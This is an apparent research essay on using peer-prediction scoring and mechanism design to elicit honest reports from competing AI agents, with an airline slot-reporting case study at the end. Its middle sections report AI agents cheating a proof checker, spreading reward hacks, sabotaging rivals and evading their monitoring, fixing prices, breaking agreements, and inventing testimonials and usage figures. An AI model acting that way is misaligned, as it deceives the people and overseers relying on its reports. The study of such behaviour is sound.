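Suppose A and B diagnose a server that won't start, and B blames the power supply. Without A's answer, the expert gives B's answer a probability of 20%. If A honestly describes a low voltage reading, the expert raises that probability to 50%, and A scores ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If A invents a disk fault and the probability falls to 10%, A scores ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.69. Each model takes turns as the source (A's role here) and the target (B's role), and its final score is the average of its scores as a source.

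The expert first reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, from which it can learn how each model tends to respond. It then predicts the target's entire text, including the reasoning. An operator could therefore score a rival developer's agent using only the agent's text and the operator's own expert, without access to the agent's parameters.

### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The operator doesn't have to know the prior. The proof resembles those for the classical rules, because the expected score again measures how much the source's answer reveals about the target's.

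The proof covers only distortions that depend on the model's own answer, so it doesn't apply to two agents that both diagnose by serial number. If every model has the same false belief about a type of disk, then under the theorem they all have an incentive to report it.

Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem instead draws each model's prior independently from one population, and limits how far the priors can vary. Let I₀ be the most that one model's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and L₀ the most by which two models' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. Honesty is then within ε of being each model's best strategy, provided the others are honest, with probability 1 − δ, if the participants and the experts each number at least

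(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. The idea is that a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs stops paying when there are many experts with different beliefs.

With four possible diagnoses, I₀ and L₀ both equal to 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The proof in the appendix refers to a bound that grows with 1/ε², which would require even more. A repair platform with three agents has far too few participants for the theorem to apply, and so did the experiments, which used a handful at a time.

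### Training a deceptive model to be truthful again

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 false answers to make it deceptive. They then tried to undo this using only peer-prediction scores.

To get the scores, the researchers had four copies of the original model answer questions from a set of 37,079 that ranged from mathematics to law. They instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. For each question, they paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

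This training restored most of the model's lost accuracy. A comparison experiment built the pairs from the grades of a judge model, which rated each answer from 1 to 10. Training on these grades restored less accuracy, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert. The peer-prediction training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been made deceptive.

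Three of the four copies were honest, however, and all four had the same knowledge. The honest copies' answers could help the expert predict one another, so the deceptive copy stood out. The experiment shows that the score can identify a deceptive copy in a mostly honest group and that a model can learn from the result. It does not show what a model would do if it could keep adjusting its answers to raise its score, because the pairs were fixed before training began.

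### Small experts and large liars

Qiu and colleagues tested whether better answers score higher by comparing Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on questions from 85 domains. The larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Separate experiments tested resistance to deception by giving copies of the same model either an honest or a deceptive prompt and measuring how well the scores distinguished them. These participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, so the 405-billion-parameter model never received the deceptive prompt. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap between the participants and the expert widened, and it still worked when the participants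 were more than 100 times the expert's size.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone relies little on a witness, so honest and dishonest testimony affect the juror's prediction similarly. But when the juror can't work out the answer and depends on the witness, a lie makes the prediction noticeably worse.

The same effect makes a strong expert a poor choice. A further test used participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was correct:

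| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the comparison between columns matters more than the individual figures. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to outscore correct ones. The largest judge did better than any expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. An operator that follows this advice still needs some known answers, but far fewer than it would need to check every report.

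Single scores are also unreliable. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participants. An operator would have to average an agent's scores over many reports before drawing conclusions about it.

The results also depend on how many participants lie. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the group was deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive participant would on the whole have scored higher by switching to honesty while the others kept lying. The liars had the same instructions but no agreed code, so this is a milder case than the coalitions of a single developer's agents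 discussed earlier.

In another test, the participants were honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, three model families from different developers. Small experts did better again. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead from ordinary training on human feedback, not from a prompt.

### Scoring the sources of a summary

Search engines now combine several web pages into one written answer, and the owners of those pages want to be included. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses inclusion as the reward. Its method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), scores each page against the others and leaves low-scoring pages out of the summary.

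To score a page, the system drafts a summary from other pages and splits it into claims. A language model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The page being scored has no influence over the claims, so its content can't skew them in its favor. The system then scores the page by the agreement rule from the server inspections, with claims in place of servers.

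The expected score of page i against page j is

2π(1 − π) αᵢαⱼ ηᵢηⱼ

where π is the share of claims that are true, α is the share on which a page takes a stance, and η is how much more often it supports true claims than false ones. Suppose half of the claims are true and two pages take a stance on all of them, each with 80% accuracy. Then η is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both, and each page scores 0.18. If one page's author reverses a quarter of its stances, its η falls to 0.3 and its score to 0.09.

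Jiang and colleagues prove that honest, careful writing becomes the best strategy as the number of claims grows. Adding more pages is not enough, because a page must reach a fixed score to be included, and its score is a reliable sign of its honesty only when there are many claims. They say a moderately large number is enough, but in the example above, their formula requires about 8,200 claims to guarantee that an author who reverses a quarter of the stances gains no more than 5% of the value of inclusion. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be enough in practice. They also show that a large number is unnecessary if a page's chance of inclusion rises in proportion to its score. An operator could get the same benefit by paying agents in proportion to their scores.

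They tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drugs. Each question came with seven documents. Four were reliable, one was correct but very short, one was plausible but false, and one contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the summary. The table shows how often the final summary gave the right answer:

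| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary told to keep majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Only claims with majority support kept | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The gain is large, but the documents suited the method. A language model had written the four reliable ones as close paraphrases of the reference answer, so they agreed because they shared a source, and they would have agreed just as well if that source had been false.

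Jiang and colleagues also added four documents that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring rewarded these documents and ranked the hijacking document above the truthful ones, while TTS gave the four added documents scores near zero. But the test did not include sources that coordinate on responses that vary from claim to claim, the case in which agreement rules fail.

### How often models make the same mistakes

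The proof for TTS assumes that different sources' errors about a claim are independent, given whether the claim is true. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem does not need this assumption, but without it a high score may reflect a shared mistake. An operator might hope that agents from competing developers would make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models in the first set, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models in the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. After controlling for the models' other features, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second.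 More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this using the wrong answers that other models chose on each question. Pairs among its 38 models still failed together more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose ordinary writing was organised most differently, which suggests that an operator could use samples of agents' writing to choose ones that make more independent mistakes.

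The figures for recent models are higher. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is roughly

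n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. Three judges from three rival companies were therefore worth about 1.4.

Models from different companies do not seem to be much more independent of one another than models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that carry out tasks. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Pairing two different models reduced the association between failures, but pairing models from different companies did not measurably reduce it further.

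### What shared mistakes do to the score

In the earlier inspections, where half of the servers were faulty, A and B were each right 80% of the time and, with independent errors, agreed 68% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, they agree with probability 0.68 + 0.32ρ, which is about 86% when ρ is 0.56. The expected score under the agreement rule is the amount by which this probability exceeds 50%. The last column gives the expected score under the log-probability rule, assuming that the expert knows all these probabilities and the agents report only "fault" or "no fault".

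| Agent B | Agreement with A | Agreement rule | Log-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 68% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 80% accurate, error correlation 0.56 | 86% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Always right | 80% | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Shared errors double B's payment under the agreement rule and quadruple it under the log-probability rule, although B is no more accurate. An agent that never errs earns less than one that shares A's mistakes. If B's developer improves B until it catches every fault, B can therefore earn more by reporting what the old version would have said. The expert who says Florida because everyone else will has the same incentive, but here the popular mistake comes from similar training.

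In this example, the problem begins when the correlation exceeds 0.375, but for agents that rarely make mistakes the threshold is closer to 0.5. Whether the problem arises therefore depends largely on which models the operator compares, and measured correlations vary widely. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

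Part of the measured correlation may come from faulty grading. If three judges are each right 92% of the time, a wrong answer key in a few percent of cases would produce a large share of their apparent errors, and all three would seem to make those errors together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six developers and found a correlation of 0.43 under one grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading. A difference of this size could decide whether an improved agent gains or loses by being honest.

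Agreement between models can still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among different models was better than several other methods at picking the correct answer from twelve candidates. Consensus helped because the models made different errors, and the errors they shared limited the benefit. However, rewarding agreement gives models a reason to imitate common mistakes, which choosing among existing answers does not.

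An operator could reduce the reward for shared mistakes by accounting for their source. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) studies human workers who may paste in a language model's answers. It adapts an agreement rule to score responses conditional on an outside source of information, such as the model's answers. On the repair platform, the operator could run its own model on the server's logs and reward A and B only for agreement that this model's answer does not explain. The agents would then get little reward for repeating an answer that any model would produce from the logs. They would still be rewarded for agreeing through a private code, because the operator's model would not have access to it.

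### Training on the score and being paid by it

Qiu and colleagues say their first theorem favours honesty both when a developer uses the scores to train a model and when a finished model reasons about how to raise its score. Their training experiment covers only the first case. One research team controlled the four participants, the expert, and the model in training, and no participant had anything to gain except its score.

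Their evaluations did use finished models, but the prompts told these models to be honest or deceptive and offered no reward for a high score. The results therefore show how the rule scores given answers, not which answers a model would choose to earn a higher score. The same is true of TTS. Jiang and colleagues found that a truthful source's score fell steadily as they reversed more of its stances, but they did not have any person or model rewrite a page to raise its score.

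Paying a rival's finished agent differs from training a model on the score, because the operator cannot change the agent's parameters or instructions. If B knows nothing about the score, the payment affects B only through its developer. The developer will compare the payment with B's other income, such as the $65 from an unnecessary disk replacement, and can retrain B on the total. That retraining would include the score, but it would run over many rounds of feedback, and the developer would gain from any shortcut that raised the total, including a code shared with another agent. The published training experiment used one fixed set of answers from a mostly honest group, so it provides little evidence about what such retraining would produce.

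If B does know the rule, the closest evidence comes from the selection experiments, in which models told about their payoffs often lied when lying raised them. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for peer prediction. An experimenter would explain the score to agents from different developers, show them the real evidence along with an easy shared signal such as a warning light, and record which of the two they report.

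## Observation: groups and markets of AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided what each agent would report on and when. In other studies, agents worked or traded together for longer, and also chose whom to tell, what to leave out and whether to speak at all.

### One hundred copies of one model

In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, published in September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean. Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) describes the set-up and results. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they had a single developer. They could post on a public board, send private messages, read accepted proofs in a shared library and file bug reports. Their instructions forbade cheating, and once a proof of a problem was accepted,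 the problem was closed to all other agents.

After the group had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to exploit a weakness in the automatic proof checker. The method spread through the library and private messages over about 27 minutes, and agents used it to make the checker accept false proofs of the other 34 problems. About 14 agents cheated, five of them after first following the rules. About 24 reported the cheating, and the other 62 never learned of it.

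One agent lost a difficult problem, looked up the winning proof and saw that it was false. It warned other agents, filed bug reports and then stopped working. Another agent tested the weakness and then posted a public warning. Some agents argued that the cheats should lose their credit and the problems should be reopened. But no agent could remove a proof, block another agent or impose a penalty, and nobody read the bug reports as they came in.

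The agents earned nothing for reporting, and their reasons for doing it are unclear. Their instructions required genuine proofs, so some may have treated reporting as part of the task. Some may have wanted another chance at problems they had lost, but that motive doesn't fit the agent that stopped working or another that left the simulation after its report, since both gave up the chance to solve more problems. Training may also have contributed, because models learn from a great deal of human writing in which people expose fraud.

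Agents from rival developers would have a stronger motive to report one another. If the operator of the repair platform excluded A for cheating, B would win the job at C's price of $70 and make $15. But B would make the same $15 if the operator acted on a false accusation. Suppose the operator investigates one accusation in five and acts on the rest without checking. A false accusation then earns B an average of $12 before any fine, so the fine for an accusation found to be false must exceed $60 to deter B. In the DeepMind study, any agent could open a suspicious proof and check it, but an accusation that A pads its costs comes with no such evidence.

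A developer could also instruct its agent B to report cheating by A and C but not by the developer's other agents. The DeepMind agents all had the same rules and worked for the same researchers, so nobody had a reason to give them such an instruction.

### When warnings come too late

Honest reports help only if other agents act on them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using one model at a time. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

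Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, while 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. A single sentence about the rules also increased cheating. Of the agents that read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. This complicates mechanism design, because a payment rule can influence agents only if they know it, and stating a flawed rule clearly also shows them which cheats will be accepted.

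Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the shared record showed a cheat without a label, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. This may explain why the DeepMind agents' warnings failed. The checker had already accepted the false proofs and placed them in the library, where they looked like approved work.

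Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against copying. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated too. An operator that publishes a false report to expose it may therefore teach other agents how to lie. It could instead withhold the details and delay acceptance until it has run checks that the agents can't see. If it has already accepted a false report, it can say so. In one experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

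Vaid's researchers arranged for honest agents to post the warnings, so these results concern how agents respond to reports. But the agents themselves chose whether to report the faulty test. All 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported it, even though they could see a cheat that had been accepted and reporting meant failing the test. This doesn't establish that one developer's agents are generally more honest, since Vaid notes that another research group found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

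### What groups of Claude agents told one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with groups made up entirely of the company's own Claude models. In one, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no direct way to communicate, by reading the public listings.

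An operator would give agents the same opportunity if it published their past cost reports, perhaps to prove that it followed its own rules. A, B and C could all drift towards $70 without exchanging messages. Separate ownership wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since all three developers would profit from the higher price.

Copies of one model can also coordinate by accident. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave a branch of the code the same name. Under peer prediction, copies of a model might settle on the same irrelevant signal, such as a server's serial number, without planning to. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

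Some groups failed because agents did not share what they knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other Claude models. No agent in these groups had a reason to lie. An operator can reduce such failures by collecting each agent's observations separately before the agents discuss them.

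Anthropic also tested how well agents notice other agents' lies. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but the listener had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. A competitor would be harder to catch than this scout, because it could lie only about servers that no other agent had inspected.

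Conflicting instructions led to deliberate deception even between copies of the same model. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another, and they began sabotaging each other's work. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its version identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Results differed widely between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some came only after one agent had locked the others out.

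In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a performance contest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measurements that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The others accepted the result and gave up their own versions. Such a contest can mislead even when every measurement is accurate. On the repair platform, a fast but careless agent could propose ranking everyone by repair time, so the operator should choose the measure rather than the agents.

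### Agents bargaining for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market, run in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained in the company's chat system without further human involvement. The company ran four versions of the market and carried out the trades from one. In that version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

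Some agents disclosed information that helped the other side. One agent looking for a bicycle announced publicly that it had up to $100 to spend. Another offered a folding bike, said it was about ten years old and needed some work, and suggested $75. They settled on $65. The buyer's agent gained nothing obvious by revealing its limit, and a tougher seller could have used it to ask for more. No rule made either disclosure profitable, so these agents were more open than self-interested bargainers would be in theory. These are individual examples, and Anthropic doesn't report how often agents revealed budgets or concealed defects.

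Other statements were untrue. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The lie brought no apparent advantage to the employee it represented, so it looks more like a habit from training than a bargaining strategy.

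The experiment also suggests that people may not notice when an agent represents them badly. In two versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some employees the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Across all four versions, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences mattered. Yet employees rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score.

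On the repair platform, a firm renting agent A might likewise fail to notice that A misreports its costs. A second-price rule makes honest reports profitable for the firm, but the firm can act on that incentive only if it can tell when A has lost it money.

Project Deal involved real goods, but its participants were colleagues trading small items, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Anthropic had also built both models, so it could not lose business to a rival developer if an agent disclosed too much.

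### Several developers' models in one market

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In a test that news outlets reported in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms.

According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that all three agents agree to charge at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller and reduced its profit per bottle by only a cent. Its promise was cheap talk, since the agreement had no penalty for breaking it.

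Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts don't show which model was least trustworthy, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break them. Opus 5 won with the highest average balance despite breaking agreements, but it is unclear whether it would have earned more by keeping them.

Earlier versions of the test produced both false statements and price-fixing. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. A supplier can rarely check such a claim, just as the repair platform's operator can rarely check A's cost. Fable 5 was also the only model to start price-fixing when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In February, Futurism had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised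 the price of bottled water to $3.

Andon Labs adds that Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned the deceptive tactics of earlier models, but Fable 5 used them again. A good record with one version of an agent is therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave, even if both come from the same developer.

These markets mixed models from different developers, but the developers were not competing. Andon Labs ran every machine, and no developer kept the simulated profits, so the agents deceived without encouragement from a developer with money at stake. The tests can't show how developers would respond if their revenue depended on the reports. A developer might train its agent to deceive more skilfully, or to be more honest to protect the company's reputation.

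### False descriptions and the agents that read them

An agent's description of itself is often the first thing a customer sees, for example on an agent card, the file in which a provider lists an agent's abilities. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied how customers' agents respond to false descriptions. They simulated markets in which some agents ordered meals or building work for customers and others represented the businesses. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and reported results for each model.

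The researchers added false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide, or invented reviews from satisfied customers to the description of one business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but two smaller models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to the dishonest business. Because the researchers wrote the lies, the results indicate how much an agent could gain by lying but not how often one would choose to.

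An honest description may also go unread. The first offer to arrive won 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a quick reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If the repair platform's operator used such an agent to choose between A, B and C, a developer would gain more from a faster reply than from an accurate one. The operator can avoid this by collecting all the offers before its agent sees any of them.

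Agents have also exaggerated without researchers telling them to. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines emails in which agents from several developers promoted their projects to outsiders. Claude agents invented usage figures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials. The only reason one agent gave for inventing its figures, in its recorded reasoning, was that they would "demonstrate relevance". GPT-5's seven emails included made-up endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven were truthful. There are too few emails to rank the models in general, but they show that agents sometimes inflate claims about their own work even when no payment is at stake.

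Marketplaces for agent skills provide evidence on a larger scale. A skill is a package of instructions and code that lets an agent do a particular task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) compared what 770 listings declared about their access to a user's computer with what the packages contained:

| Declared access compared with the package | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 166 | 22% |
| Too little only | 300 | 39% |
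| Too much only | 147 | 19% |
| Too little of one kind and too much of another | 157 | 20% |

Listings most often failed to declare that a package could run system commands or send data over the network, which makes the package look safer than it is. When the researchers ran packages from these listings, they recorded 91 using at least one of the kinds of access under study, and 54 of those used a kind that their listing had not declared. The figures don't separate deliberate concealment from carelessness. They also cover access rather than skill, and a listing could declare its access accurately but still advertise repairs that the agent can't do.

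Exaggerated skill is harder to measure because agent cards contain so little information about skill. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that neither A2A cards nor MCP tool descriptions have a field for how often an agent succeeds or for evidence of its claimed abilities. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish the same card. Mittal compares this with Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only the price of an average one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

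Suppose half the agents on the repair platform succeed 90% of the time and spend $80 per attempt, while the other half succeed 50% of the time and spend $40. A working server is worth $100 to the operator. If the operator can't tell the agents apart, an attempt is worth $70 on average, so the operator won't pay more than that. The reliable agents leave because $70 doesn't cover their $80 cost, even though their work is worth $90. Mittal's argument is theoretical and doesn't show whether this has happened on real platforms.

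Mittal proposes that agents publish reproducible test results, that customers test them on tasks with known answers, and that both kinds of evidence expire when a developer changes the model. Honest advertising is the better choice when passing these checks dishonestly costs more than exaggeration earns. Reliability matters even more when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

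### Reputation as a check on false claims

Anthropic remarks that agents now enter markets with "no reputation to lose". Researchers have begun to use simulations to test whether having a reputation would make agents honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies sellers who know what a customer needs and whose advice the customer can't check, even afterwards. B's false report of a failing disk is the same kind of case. Sellers with ordinary or explicitly selfish instructions tried to defraud customers whenever they could. When the researchers made the sellers care about fairness or total welfare, the fraud almost disappeared.

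Reputation had mixed effects on the sellers' honesty. Over 16 rounds, most customers learned to take part in the market, but they focused on low prices and ignored what the sellers stood to gain from each treatment. The sellers kept trying to cheat. On the repair platform, the operator would therefore need to do more than keep hiring whichever agent charges least per disk, since that agent can make up the difference with unnecessary replacements.

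*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports more success with merchants that made unsupported claims about their products. The merchants dropped the claims when a penalty reduced their sales and they then received a second prompt to reflect on the loss, but not when they were only told that such claims would damage their reputation. The effect held for every model tested.

The researchers controlled both the penalty and the merchants' prompts, whereas the operator of the repair platform controls only the penalty. B's developer can escape that penalty by registering B again under a new name, if the operator allows it.

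## Observation: rival organisations reporting under shared rules

The vending-machine agents earned simulated profits, and their developers had nothing at stake. Airlines, banks and hospitals, which face real competitors and losses, have reported private information under shared rules for decades. In each industry, the rules rewarded a particular kind of false or missing report.

### Airlines that kept quiet about delays

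Bad weather can cut an airport's landings from 60 an hour to 30. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then runs a ground delay program, which gives each incoming flight a landing slot and delays its takeoff to match. To avoid wasting slots, the FAA has to know which flights are late or cancelled, and at first only the airlines know this.

Until the late 1990s, the FAA ranked flights by their latest estimated arrival times, using a procedure called Grover-Jack. Suppose flights are due every minute from 9:00, and bad weather leaves room for one landing every two minutes. The flight due at 9:10 is eleventh in line and gets the 9:20 slot. A mechanical fault then delays it by ten minutes, but it can still make that slot. If the airline reports the fault before the FAA ranks the flights, the plane falls behind the one due at 9:20 and lands at 9:40, 20 minutes later than if the airline had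 said nothing.

Jensen's *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* (1999) explains that this double penalty discouraged airlines from updating their arrival times. The FAA acknowledged that airlines "would simply not send in information" that harmed them, in an account quoted in Schummer and Vohra's *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (2013). When an airline hid a problem and had no other flight ready, the slot went unused, according to Kellogg Insight's *Which Plane Lands Last?* (2012). This evidence comes from people who knew the system, and none of them counted the withheld reports. Lacher and Klein's *Air Carrier Operations and Collaborative Decision-Making Study* (1993) cites an FAA analyst who compared dealings between the agency and the airlines to the game Battleship, in which each player fires blindly to find out what the other is doing.

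The FAA's new rule, ration-by-schedule, ranks flights by their original schedule. The flight due at 9:10 gets the 9:20 slot no matter what its airline later reports. According to Jensen, the change took effect at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, at two more airports in April, and at all major US airports in September.

A second procedure, Compression, rewards airlines for giving up slots they can't use. Suppose airline P cancels a flight that had the 9:00 slot. P's next flight has the 9:30 slot and can't arrive before 9:20. Compression first tries to fill the 9:00 slot with another of P's flights. None can use it, so the slot is offered to other airlines. Airline Q's flight in the 9:20 slot could land at 9:00, so it moves up and P receives the 9:20 slot in exchange. P's next flight then lands ten minutes earlier than planned. If P had hidden the cancellation, neither flight would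 have moved up.

### What the airlines' reports looked like afterwards

Before the reform, cancellation notices were sporadic and on average reached the FAA after a flight's scheduled departure (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000, *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*). *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) compared when the FAA would have learned of each cancellation with and without the airlines' new messages, using flights to San Francisco that airlines cancelled between January 1998 and May 1999. The messages moved the average notice from 29 minutes after scheduled departure to 48 minutes before it.

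Both figures behind the 77-minute difference describe the same flights in the same months, so the difference doesn't compare airlines' behaviour before and after the reform. The reform also gave airlines their first direct way to send a cancellation message. Previously they had to telephone or substitute another flight. Some of the improvement therefore came from easier reporting, and these data can't separate that effect from the effect of better incentives.

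Predictions of departure times come closer to a before-and-after measure. Ball and colleagues averaged the error in predictions made during the six hours before departure, on days with a ground delay program. Between January 1998 and June 1999, the error fell from 28.8 to 26.0 minutes for flights to San Francisco and from 25.5 to 22.3 minutes for flights to Newark. The gain was modest, and the error had begun to fall before January 1998, although the airlines had started sending data several months before the new rules took effect.

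Compression reduced FAA-assigned flight delays by an average of 12.7% across airports. Ball and colleagues estimate that airlines could have achieved about half of that reduction by rearranging their own flights, as the old rules already allowed. The other half required exchanges between competitors.

### What the proofs found later

The FAA had used Compression for about 15 years before Schummer and Vohra published a proof that an airline cannot gain by misreporting its flights' earliest possible arrival times. If it reports a time later than the true one, the flight gets the same slot or a later one. If it reports an earlier time, either nothing changes or the flight gets a slot it can't reach. The proof assumes that an airline considers itself better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later.

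The guarantee does not extend to cancellations. In an example by Schummer and Vohra, P has cancelled the flights in slots 1 and 3, and Q has cancelled the flight in slot 2. Four flights remain:

| Flight | Earliest slot it can use | Slot at the start | Final slot if P reports both cancellations | Final slot if P hides the one in slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's flight | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Q's first flight | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
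| Q's second flight | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
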